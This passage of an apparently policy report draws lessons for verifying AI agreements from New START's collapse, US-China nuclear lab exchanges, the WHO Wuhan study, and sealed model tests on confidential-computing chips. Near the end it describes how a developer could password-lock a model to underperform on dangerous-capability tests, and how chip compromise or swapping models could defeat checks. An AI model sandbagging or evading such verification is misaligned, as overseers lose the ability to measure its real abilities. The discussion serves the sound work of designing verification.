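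The charge about the bases raised a more serious security problem than the complaint about flights. An inspector counting warheads might also notice damage from an attack, repairs or new air defences. The war had made this information more valuable, though the inspection rules had not changed. The State Department replied that the treaty let both sides protect the facilities they opened to inspectors. Russia's August 2022 statement had not mentioned any attacks, so the attacks do not explain why it first refused inspections.

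### The legal arguments

Russia based its August 2022 exemption on a clause that let a host temporarily exempt sites "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty", according to DFNC's *Temporary Measures*. The United States argued that the clause was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had named none. The American reading is more convincing, though the word "exceptional" gave Russia some room to argue. If a host could exempt every site until it was satisfied with the other country's travel rules, its duty to accept inspections would mean very little.

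Russia had a weaker case over the Cairo meeting. The treaty set a 45-day limit, and the State Department found no provision that excused the delay for the reasons Russia gave. Lawfare, an American legal publication, concludes that both the exemption and the delay broke the treaty.

The alleged American breach concerned 56 missile launchers on submarines and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States had stopped counting them toward the treaty limit because, it said, it had altered them so that they could no longer use nuclear weapons. Russia said it could not confirm this. In March 2023 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed, so if Russia was right about all 97, the true total was 897.

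However, Russia had made this complaint for years and still agreed to extend the treaty in 2021. The State Department said it had shown Russia the altered equipment and agreed to extra voluntary measures for the submarine launchers. Russian inspectors could have examined the results. By stopping inspections and refusing to attend the commission, Russia gave up its best means of proving its case.

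Russia also argued that American hostility amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances since the two countries signed the treaty. New START had no provision for suspension, so Russia had to justify suspending it under general treaty law, which allows suspension in some cases of serious breach or fundamental change. But a state cannot normally rely on a change that results from its own breach of international law, and relations had collapsed largely because Russia invaded Ukraine.

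The American countermeasures had a firmer legal basis. A state may withhold some of what it owes another state to bring it back into compliance, if the response is proportionate and reversible. The United States withheld its data update in March 2023. From 1 June it also withheld notifications about the status and location of its weapons, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped providing data from missile tests. The last step barely counted as a countermeasure, because the treaty required the two sides to exchange this data only for launches they had agreed on, and they had not agreed on any.

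The United States had said for months that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. The visa decision weakened that position, because after 1 June American rules did prevent them. The United States offered to reverse the measures if Russia returned to compliance, and on 2 June it proposed arms control talks without preconditions. Russia reportedly rejected the talks.

### What ended and what continued

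Without inspections, neither country could look at a missile and confirm how many warheads it carried. Other sources of information lasted longer.

| Part of the system | What it provided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | A count of the warheads on a chosen missile | Stopped in March 2020 and never resumed |
| Data updates every six months | Total warheads, and the number at each base | Russia made its last declaration in September 2022 |
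| Notifications | Changes in the status and location of weapons | Russia stopped in February 2023, the United States in June |
| Satellites | Views of bases and launchers, but no reliable warhead count | Continued |
| Warnings of missile launches | Notice before a test | Continued after the suspension |
| Limits on weapons | A cap on each country's forces | Both countries said they would observe them until the treaty expired |

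Missile launch warnings continued because they were given under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States also kept giving notice of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. If the United States and China ever agree on inspections of AI sites, it would be wise to put their incident channel in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over access does not interrupt it.

US confidence that Russia was complying with the warhead limit declined slowly. In January 2023 the United States thought Russia had probably been below the limit at the end of 2022. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department said with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of the year. The department acknowledged that inspections and data updates would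 not have removed all its uncertainty.

A country's warhead total can change quickly even when it complies with the treaty, so an old declaration soon becomes a poor guide to the current number. Russia declared 1,474 warheads in the spring of 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*, and its total rose by 75, to 1,549, in about six months.

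### Whether a stronger commission would have helped

The commission had worked while both governments wanted it to. Their officials had met 19 times by February 2023 and had agreed, among other things, to change the rules for exchanging data from missile tests. But the commission could not make a government attend. Russia missed the 45-day deadline and, in March 2023, promptly rejected an American proposal for an emergency session.

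An arbitrator with binding powers might have helped with the dispute over travel by establishing, in the autumn of 2022, whether Russian inspectors had a usable route to the United States. If they did, Russia would have lost its main public excuse, and if not, the United States would have been under pressure to arrange one.

Such a ruling probably would not have brought the inspections back. According to the State Department, every subject Russia had asked to discuss was already on the Cairo agenda. In December 2022 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said it was impossible to discuss strategic stability while ignoring events in Ukraine. Anatoly Antonov, the Russian ambassador in Washington, said in February that arms control could not progress unless the United States reconsidered its policy towards Russia. The commission's officials could negotiate over flights and missile launchers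 but had no authority to change American policy on the war.

These statements suggest that Russia was mainly bargaining. Heather Williams, an American arms control specialist, thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage to end American support for Ukraine. Russia may also have been trying to hide a small excess of warheads, since its declared total was so close to the limit. A purely procedural obstacle is the least likely explanation, because Russia showed little interest in American offers to receive its inspectors.

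The long pause may have made it easier for Russia to refuse inspections. By August 2022 there had been none for more than two years, so Russia would have had to approve the inspectors' return to its bases during a war. If the inspections had never stopped, it would have had to end regular visits, which might have been politically harder. Governments that pause inspections for a practical reason could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start when to resume them.

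### The treaty's expiry

In July 2025 President Donald Trump reportedly said that he was interested in maintaining the treaty's limits (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In September Putin offered to keep to them after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) warned in January 2026 that without limits each country could add hundreds of weapons within weeks, and that their deployed forces could double within a few years. The two governments made no formal agreement to keep the limits, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

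It is unclear whether any informal restraint followed. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked, which would have run until August. But the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026), wrote that the two countries had no treaty, tacit understanding or negotiations on limiting their arsenals. It said that the United States had shown no interest in Putin's offer because China was building up its forces, and that Washington wanted China included in any new agreement.

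In 2021 the United States and Russia used the only extension the treaty allowed. Putin later proposed that both countries informally promise to keep its limits, but the United States declined. His offer, as publicly described, did not include a return of inspectors. Russia nevertheless blames the United States for the treaty's end. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, said in July that Washington's position had prevented an extension.

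The end of the treaty also reduced what Congress learns about Russian forces. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*, the American government's duty to send the Senate annual reports on Russian compliance lapsed with the treaty.

On 19 October Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping. The next day the Kremlin called for urgent talks but said the talks would have to take British and French weapons into account. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from Russian state media, reports that the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That declaration does not limit the number of warheads or give anyone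 the right to count them.

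## Scientific cooperation with China on nuclear security and in Wuhan

New START and the treaties before it did not cover China, so American inspectors had no right to enter Chinese nuclear sites. American scientists nevertheless visited some of them by invitation, and from 1994 to 1999 weapons laboratories in the two countries worked together on protecting nuclear material. The visits produced useful work, but the exchange ended after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing weapons secrets. In 2021 Chinese and foreign scientists studied the origins of Covid-19 together in Wuhan. The foreign scientists entered the laboratory at the centre of the dispute, but they did not get many of the records they needed to interpret what its staff told them.

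### American visitors at Chinese weapons sites

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes how Agnew walked through the site's tunnels and took home rock for Los Alamos to analyse. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what American visitors learned about the tunnels' geology and depth later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

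Five more Americans visited Lop Nur in June 1990. Three were connected with intelligence analysis, and the Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists from Los Alamos. In February 1994 a delegation from the Chinese weapons programme toured the laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the 1990 visit. The US Department of Energy refused. Hecker gives no reason for the refusal, but the department had let a Soviet team work at that site in 1988.

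China did not retaliate. In October 1994 it admitted Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, and four colleagues to Mianyang, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. He found primitive laboratories and candid scientists. On 7 October, the week of his visit, the academy exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur without Hecker's knowledge. His hosts could be open about the site they showed him and still not mention an important test elsewhere.

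### The laboratory exchange

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to set up scientific contacts between the three American laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), Prindle, who managed the China programmes at Sandia, lists three aims that the two sides agreed on: to develop technology for arms control and nonproliferation, to build trust by sharing information about how each country ran its nuclear facilities, and to create lasting professional relationships.

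The American government also had more immediate aims. It wanted China to join the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which both countries signed in 1996, and it suspected Chinese organisations of supplying nuclear technology to Pakistan. Hecker worried that China might not be guarding its nuclear material well, because he had seen the risks in Russia after the Soviet collapse. The Chinese scientists were more interested in basic research. Hecker proposed including some, along with the safety of nuclear weapons, but the State Department limited the exchange to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material.

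The narrower programme was easier to defend in Washington, where officials feared Chinese espionage. But Hecker writes that under it Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists, because the two sides could no longer follow up the research they had discussed at Mianyang.

### Limits on visits

Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who took part in the exchange, describes the controls on it in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the White House and other agencies approved every subject in advance. The laboratories checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors and kept them out of areas where staff did classified work, except for the director's office, which they could enter for reasons of protocol. Visitors could see selected unclassified facilities with an escort.

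American travellers also faced restrictions. Counterintelligence officers briefed them before each trip to China and questioned them afterwards. The delegations brought their own interpreters, moved as a group, booked their own hotels and spoke only English, even if some members knew Chinese. The US embassy in Beijing had to approve each visit.

The programme was closely supervised despite its small size. At its peak it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. China and the United States each covered their own costs, whereas the United States helped to pay for similar work in Russia.

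China also set limits on cooperation. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of tremors from mining in both countries, which would help seismologists tell mine blasts from secret nuclear tests. The China Academy of Engineering Physics said the work was outside its field. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined because the data might reveal the yields of past explosions. The fear was plausible, since the Americans were already using the geology of Lop Nur to estimate those yields. By late 1998, however, the joint steering committee had identified seismic monitoring work that the Northwest Institute might do.

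### The 1998 demonstration

The main product of the exchange was a working model of a secure store for nuclear material, at a laboratory of the China Institute of Atomic Energy about 45 kilometres from Beijing. According to Johnston and colleagues, the two sides opened it on 21 July 1998, though Hecker dates the opening to June. The institute does civilian research, so the Americans did not have to enter a weapons plant.

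The system had to show who entered the room and whether any material was missing. China provided the room, the nuclear material and instruments that measure such material without damaging it. The Americans provided sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and software to account for the material. Scientists from both countries had worked together on the specifications, and published a guide to the methods in English and Chinese. Officials and managers of Chinese nuclear sites could then see the equipment in use.

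A workshop in August 1997 had also gone well. American scientists explained how their laboratories helped the government control exports of nuclear technology. To attend, 18 Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to Beijing. Prindle reports that the US embassy valued the workshop as its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

These results show that visits between rival weapons laboratories can produce useful work without either side revealing its weapons. Neither side tried to verify the other's arsenal, so the results do not show whether it could have done so. It is also uncertain how much the demonstration improved security at Chinese military sites. Hecker believes the wider cooperation greatly improved protection at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he acknowledges that Americans do not know how much of it the military sites adopted.

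### The Cox Committee's allegations

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October it also began to look at nuclear espionage. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA a document containing classified information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The committee finished its secret report on 3 January 1999 and published a censored version on 25 May. All five Republicans and four Democrats on the committee had approved the report, according to Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report*.

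The committee claimed that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. It also criticised the laboratory exchange, saying that visits and conferences helped China identify and approach American weapons scientists outside official meetings. It said that Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims, and that the US government had never properly weighed the risks of such programmes against their benefits.

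Di Capua overstates the passage he quotes when he says the committee accused the exchange of being a "pipeline" for nuclear secrets. But he is right that the committee gave no evidence that any secret had leaked through the exchange and did not discuss the security controls. The dates also make a link with the best-known leak less likely, because the exchange held its first workshops in 1996, the year after the informant handed over the document about the W-88. Earlier visits could in principle have contributed to that leak, but the committee did not show that they did.

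The wider charge of espionage was better founded. A panel under retired Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence agencies' assessment and concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying. The panel thought China had probably used the information to guide its own designs rather than to copy American warheads. Nobody could tell how much China owed to spying and how much to published research, contacts with scientists or its own work. The panel recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, including their possible benefits for safety and nonproliferation.

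Representative John Spratt, a Democrat on the Cox Committee, had voted for its report but said it was "a reach" to claim that stolen secrets had given China design information equal to America's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). Johnston and colleagues found factual errors in the report and thought several of its conclusions unwarranted. Di Capua's defence of the exchange deserves some caution because he had worked on it, but the committee could have answered him by naming a secret that the exchange had revealed.

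Beijing denied all the allegations. Zhu Bangzao, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 27 May that China had "never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country", the Arms Control Association reported. China later published a long reply attributing its weapons to its own research. This denial was far too broad, given the Jeremiah panel's findings. Lewis Franklin, who wrote another chapter of the Stanford assessment, rejected many of the Cox Committee's claims but thought the Chinese ambassador had been untruthful in denying all espionage.

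### The end of the exchange

China began to withdraw in February 1999, after some of the committee's conclusions became public. The Northwest Institute said the seismic work would have to wait for a better time, and the China Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, pulled out of a meeting at Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's presence at an American weapons laboratory would inflame feelings further.

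In May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Medeiros (2001) reports that Beijing then suspended nearly all its nonproliferation talks with the United States until July 2000. The bombing probably made the exchange harder to restart, but it cannot have caused the first cancellations, which came three months earlier. American agencies and members of Congress were also discouraging contact with the Chinese by then. Neither side claimed that a visit had gone wrong.

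The accusations also hurt other people. In March 1999 the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom the FBI suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and after a long time in solitary confinement he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Many people in China believed that their country's famous weapons scientists had succeeded through theft, and Chinese colleagues told Hecker that this had deeply hurt some of them.

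This helps explain why the exchange did not resume when relations improved. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, told Hecker he wanted to restart the exchange. But General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, first wanted a letter from the US Department of Energy stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the weapons laboratories, could get agreement in Washington to the word "legal" but not to "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration sent the letter.

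Cooperation with China's civilian institutes continued. American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a nuclear security training centre opened in Beijing in 2016. The military laboratories mostly stayed out of this work, but their cooperation with Russian weapons institutes, which began in the early 1990s, was still going on in 2020.

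### The joint study in Wuhan

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, cannot enter a country without the government's consent. In May 2020 its member states asked it to look for the animal source of the virus that causes Covid-19, and that summer it agreed terms with China for a joint study. Chinese scientists would do the first research and then review it with foreign experts. The terms did not provide for any laboratory audits.

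Accusations came before this visit, but after the successful visits between the nuclear laboratories. In May 2020 Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, claimed there was "enormous evidence" that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, but he did not publish it. Chinese officials therefore had reason to expect that Washington would use anything embarrassing the team found against them, even if it had no bearing on the virus's origin.

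The joint team had 17 Chinese members, led by the public health official Liang Wannian, and 17 international members, led by Peter Ben Embarek, a WHO food safety specialist. One international member, Peter Daszak, ran an American organisation that had funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. He knew the institute's work well, but critics objected that he was helping to assess his own organisation's partner.

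The international members arrived in Wuhan on 14 January 2021 and left on 10 February. They spent their first two weeks in quarantine, so they had less than two weeks to visit hospitals, markets and laboratories. On 3 February they spent about three and a half hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where they met senior staff, including Shi Zhengli, who led its bat coronavirus research. They discussed the institute's work, safety procedures and employees' health. The staff said that nobody had reported an illness like Covid-19 before December 2019 and that antibody tests had found no infections among them.

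The visitors did not check these statements against laboratory notebooks or medical files. China's refusal was only part of the reason. The institute had taken a database of virus samples offline, saying that hackers had been attacking it. Daszak later said that the team had not asked to see the database, partly because he already knew roughly what it contained. Outsiders could not check its contents for themselves.

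The joint report, which the WHO published on 30 March, rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" and transmission of the virus from bats to people through another animal likely or very likely. Ben Embarek said in a Danish television documentary that August that the two halves of the team had argued about the laboratory until 48 hours before the end of the mission. The rating was partly the result of a negotiation, since according to him his Chinese counterpart agreed to mention the possibility of an accident on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of it.

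### The missing patient records

The most important dispute during the visit concerned data on 174 people who had fallen ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said its foreign members had asked for anonymous details of each patient but received mainly a summary. Individual records might have shown what doctors asked each patient, where the patient had been and how investigators decided who belonged on the list. Dwyer said such data were standard in an outbreak investigation.

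Liang replied that Chinese law did not allow visitors to copy or photograph some of the data, but that both halves of the team had analysed it together in Wuhan. Daszak also said that the team had received important new information. These accounts can be reconciled, because foreign scientists may have seen useful tables on a colleague's screen without being able to take the underlying records away, reanalyse them with another method or show them to anyone who doubted the result.

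Chinese researchers looked for earlier cases by reviewing about 76,000 records of patients treated in October and November 2019, and found 92 whose illnesses might have been Covid-19. They obtained blood from 67 of these patients more than a year later, and all the antibody tests were negative. If such a late test detected 70% of past infections (an invented figure), the researchers would have had about a 49% chance of missing a single real case among the 92 patients, and about a 12% chance of missing all of them if there had been three. The negative tests were therefore evidence against a large early outbreak among these patients, but much weaker evidence against a few early cases. The tests also didn't cover any infected patients whom the first review had wrongly excluded, and foreigners could look for that mistake only by examining the original records.

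On the day the report appeared, the United States and 13 other governments, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, issued a statement of concern that the study had started late and lacked "complete, original data and samples". Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, also said that the team had struggled to get raw data and had not assessed a possible laboratory accident extensively enough. Most of the 14 governments were American allies, but Tedros had faced American accusations of being too friendly to China, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to Beijing.

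### China's rejection of laboratory audits

On 16 July 2021 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general of the World Health Organization, proposed a second phase of research into the origins of Covid-19. It would include further studies of animals and markets, and audits of laboratories in the area where doctors had found the first cases. An audit could have checked what staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had said in February against their records.

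China rejected the plan six days later. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, said it showed arrogance towards science. Chinese officials argued that the joint report had already settled the question of the laboratory and that the next phase should look in other countries. But the February visit had not been an audit, and the report's rating depended heavily on what the laboratory's staff had told the team.

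In August China made a counter-demand. Its ambassador in Geneva, Chen Xu, asked the WHO to investigate Fort Detrick, the American biological defence centre in Maryland that a Soviet team had toured in 1991, and a coronavirus laboratory at the University of North Carolina. China had not produced good evidence that the pandemic began at either place, and the first known outbreak was in Wuhan. The demand made the request for an audit look like part of a quarrel between China and the United States. Unlike the matching visits to nuclear test sites in 1988, the two requests did not serve a common purpose, since investigators would have learned very little about the patients in Wuhan by visiting Maryland.

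China's refusal to admit auditors is weak evidence of where the virus came from. Officials may have wanted to hide an accident, but they may also have feared embarrassment over lax safety, poor control of the wildlife trade or the slow release of information early in the outbreak. American claims about the institute also made it politically harder to admit auditors, whatever they would have found.

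### The advisory group's report of 2025

The WHO set up a new advisory group of 27 scientists from different countries in 2021 to continue the work. In early 2023, before the group had finished, a French researcher happened to notice that Chinese scientists had placed genetic data from Wuhan's Huanan market in an international database. Outsiders had not seen the data before, although the Chinese scientists had collected the samples three years earlier. Some samples that contained the virus also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. The data did not prove that any animal at the market had been infected, and the Chinese scientists soon withdrew the data. Tedros said that they should have shared it in 2020.

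The advisory group's report, published on 27 June 2025, concluded that most of the available evidence suggested the virus had passed to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident because it lacked the necessary information. Tedros said that every hypothesis had to remain open. The group's members also disagreed among themselves, and shortly before publication one resigned and three others asked for their names to be removed from the report.

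China still had not supplied three kinds of information that the WHO had requested, each of which bears on a different question.

| Information requested | What it might show |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients | When the virus began to spread, and whether it entered people more than once |
| Details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets | Which species and suppliers investigators should trace |
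| Records of research and safety at Wuhan's laboratories | Whether any laboratory held a closely related virus or had an accident |

The Chinese government disputes that it has been uncooperative. In an April 2025 policy paper, it said that it had shared its findings openly and suggested that the virus might have appeared in the United States first. Only China could supply the patients' records, but the WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the origin of the virus, and the advisory group did not get full access to those either.

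A second visit to the Wuhan Institute of Virology would have done little to fill these gaps unless the visitors could read its files. The Americans who entered the Chinese nuclear laboratory in 1998 did not have this problem, because they had come to demonstrate equipment and could watch it work. Investigators of a past event depend on records made at the time. After an AI incident, those records would be the developer's logs. Governments would find it easier to agree on preserving and sharing these logs before an incident, when they did not yet know whom the evidence would embarrass.

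The nuclear exchange already had strict security rules, but the Cox Committee did not mention them. The exchange needed a different kind of protection, a joint public account of what each government had gained, and the two governments had not published one. When General Qian later asked for one, officials in Washington could no longer agree to it. They might have found it easier to sign in July 1998, when both governments were pleased with the demonstration. American and Chinese officials who exchange AI testing methods amid the present accusations of distillation could publish such an account after each round of work.

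## Ways to test a model without exposing the site

Foreign scientists in Wuhan could not take individual patient records away and check them, so they had to rely partly on what their hosts told them. Arms control specialists have long looked for ways to give inspectors a reliable answer about something the host will not hand over. One is to let inspectors in but cover what they must not see. Another is to replace them with a measuring device or a computer program. With every method, each side still has to trust somebody, such as the inspectors, a chip maker or the government of a third country.

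### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has detailed rules for managed access. Any member state can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention's inspections, to carry out a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member state. The host has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The American drug industry later wanted the opposite rule for biological sites.

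When the inspectors arrive, the host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. It may also let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening them all. If it restricts access in these ways, it must make every reasonable effort to settle their concern another way. For example, a host that kept a machine covered might let them take a sample from the pipe beneath it.

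A visit of this kind can give good evidence about the rooms the inspectors enter. It can also reveal whatever a trained person notices on the way there, and the host cannot make inspectors forget what they saw. The state that asked for the inspection has to trust that the host did not remove evidence first. The host can take up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let it inside, although the inspectors can watch the site's exits while they wait. Chemical equipment is hard to remove in that time, but an AI developer could move a model's weights over a network, which inspectors watching the exits would not see.

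No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW has rehearsed them, so its staff know the procedure, but nobody knows how a hostile host would use the rules. Publicly accusing another state is politically damaging, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some violations.

### Information barriers for plutonium

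In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted to put plutonium from surplus weapons under international inspection so that neither country could use it in weapons again. The shape and exact composition of the weapon parts were secret, and an inspector with an ordinary radiation detector could have learned too much about them.

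The specialists therefore designed an information barrier. The host would put a sealed container in front of the detectors, and a computer in a shielded cabinet would compare the radiation with agreed limits. It would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether the amount was above a minimum. The inspectors would see only a red or green light for each question.

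The host feared that the cabinet might contain a hidden memory or transmitter, while the inspectors feared that the host had rigged it to show green for anything. Both fears are hard to remove at once because whoever last handles the device alone could alter it. One remedy is to build several identical devices, pick one at random for the measurement and let each side take others apart. Inspectors can also test the device on material whose properties they already know.

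The initiative ended in 2002 without placing any plutonium under inspection. Much of the technical work was done, but the governments never brought the necessary agreements into force. The American and Soviet governments had shown more determination in 1988, when they let each other's specialists use CORRTEX beside a live nuclear device.

A similar barrier for AI would need something to measure. Physicists can measure the amount and grade of plutonium. The nearest equivalent for a model is its score on a test that both sides accept.

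### A sealed test, step by step

A sealed test of an AI model relies on two technologies. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one number in a model's weights produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint without revealing the weights, and cannot swap the model later without someone noticing. The second is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The industry calls this confidential computing.

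Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combined the two in a working prototype. In slightly simplified form, a test has five steps:

1. The tester and a regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. The protected area starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement identifying both, and the participants check the signature.
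3. The developer encrypts the model's weights and the tester encrypts the questions, so that only the protected area can read them.
4. The protected area takes a fingerprint of the model and of the test, runs the test and calculates a single score.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints, which then goes into a public log.

If *H* is the hash function, the final statement has the form

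signature(*H*(model), *H*(test), score)

Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key. The signature proves that a model with a particular fingerprint received a particular score on a particular test. The tester leaves with no answers that a competitor could use for distillation, and the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train for them. The tester also no longer has to trust the host's record of the test.

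A dishonest tester might use the score to leak part of the model. A score between 0 and 100, given to one decimal place, carries about 10 bits of information. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits, so stealing it would take hundreds of billions of tests. A tester could still extract a small secret, such as the number of layers in the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the developer approve a program that lets the hidden test query the model but not read individual weights.

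### What the trials have shown

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on Amazon's cloud computers. It ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic conversation. In the protected area, the model produced fewer than two tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 per second on an ordinary graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

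Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of nearly 50. The paper's summary gives 21.7, but that figure matches the cost of the same kind of processor without protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version built on GPUs with protected modes to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. That cost would not deter a government from a test lasting a few weeks.

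They also had to compress the model to fit the available memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the fuller version on the GPU. Some of that difference came from other settings, but any loss of ability would help a host that wanted a dangerous model to look weak.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has run a trial with UK AISI and Anthropic. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), the trial showed that participants could inspect a program together and then run it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks developers and safety institutes could use the method at scale now. However, the participants were on good terms, so the trial did not test the protection against a foreign intelligence service trying to defeat it. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough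 for commercial models but warns against relying on it to protect state secrets from a country such as China or the United States.

Grading errors could also go unnoticed in a sealed test that releases only a score. In the international network's exercises, automated graders often disagreed with human reviewers.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance* that human assessors could examine selected material inside a guarded building and send out one bit, yes or no, for each judgement. The assessors might then have to accept a ban of some years on working for any government or major AI company, or in extreme cases live in isolation. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that this would be unworkable in most situations.

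A sealed test also cannot show that a model's score reflects its full ability. A developer could train a model to fail questions about biological weapons unless the user supplied a password, and the chip would correctly certify the low score. Testers could look for such behaviour by fine-tuning the model or examining its internals inside the protected area, but the developer would have to approve a more powerful test program.

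### When one rival makes the chips

The signed score is only as reliable as the chip and the secret key inside it. Schnabl and colleagues say that participants must trust the hardware vendor, which in their trial was Amazon. If China tested its models on American chips, it might fear that Washington could order the manufacturer to add a way to read the weights. If the test ran on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, American officials might suspect that Beijing could forge the score or read the questions.

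Inspecting the chips could not rule out tampering, because Harack and colleagues write that nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip after manufacture without destroying it. Destroying a random sample would give some assurance about a batch, but a saboteur might alter only a few chips and send them to the places that mattered.

Protected hardware has a mixed security record even without sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component in 2020, despite its high security rating. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in protected-computing and related security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Software updates can fix some flaws, but hardware flaws usually remain for the life of the chip. Replacing 4 million advanced AI chips at $30,000 each would cost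 $120 billion.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from different makers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This makes the scores harder to forge but the model's weights easier to steal. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two chips has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. A forger who needs matching false scores would need both chips to be compromised, which has a 1% chance. A thief needs only one compromised chip, and the chance of at least one is 19%. A Chinese developer would still have to load its model onto the American chip.

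The American chip controls of November 2026 may push more Chinese developers towards domestic chips. A test designed only for American hardware would then miss much of what runs in China. Huawei has described its own version of confidential computing, but American testers would have to decide whether to trust it.

An alternative, in principle, is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it or requiring anyone to trust the chip. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites earlier work by Yonadav Shavit, who found such proofs too inefficient for large AI models. Shavit proposed instead that the two sides agree on a neutral group of computers they could both trust.

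### Linking the test to the model in use

After a sealed test, a developer could put a different model into service. To guard against this, the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues runs the deployed model in another protected area, which compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the public log and stops if they differ. Each answer to a user comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model. This is stronger evidence than the statistical signatures that auditors can derive from a model's answers, but the developer has to run its whole service on protected chips.

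Even a minor update changes an exact fingerprint as completely as a new model does, so the two sides would need a rule for when to repeat the tests. Companies often compress models before release, which also changes the fingerprint. The prototype can certify that one file is a compressed version of another, but this does not prove that the two behave the same way.

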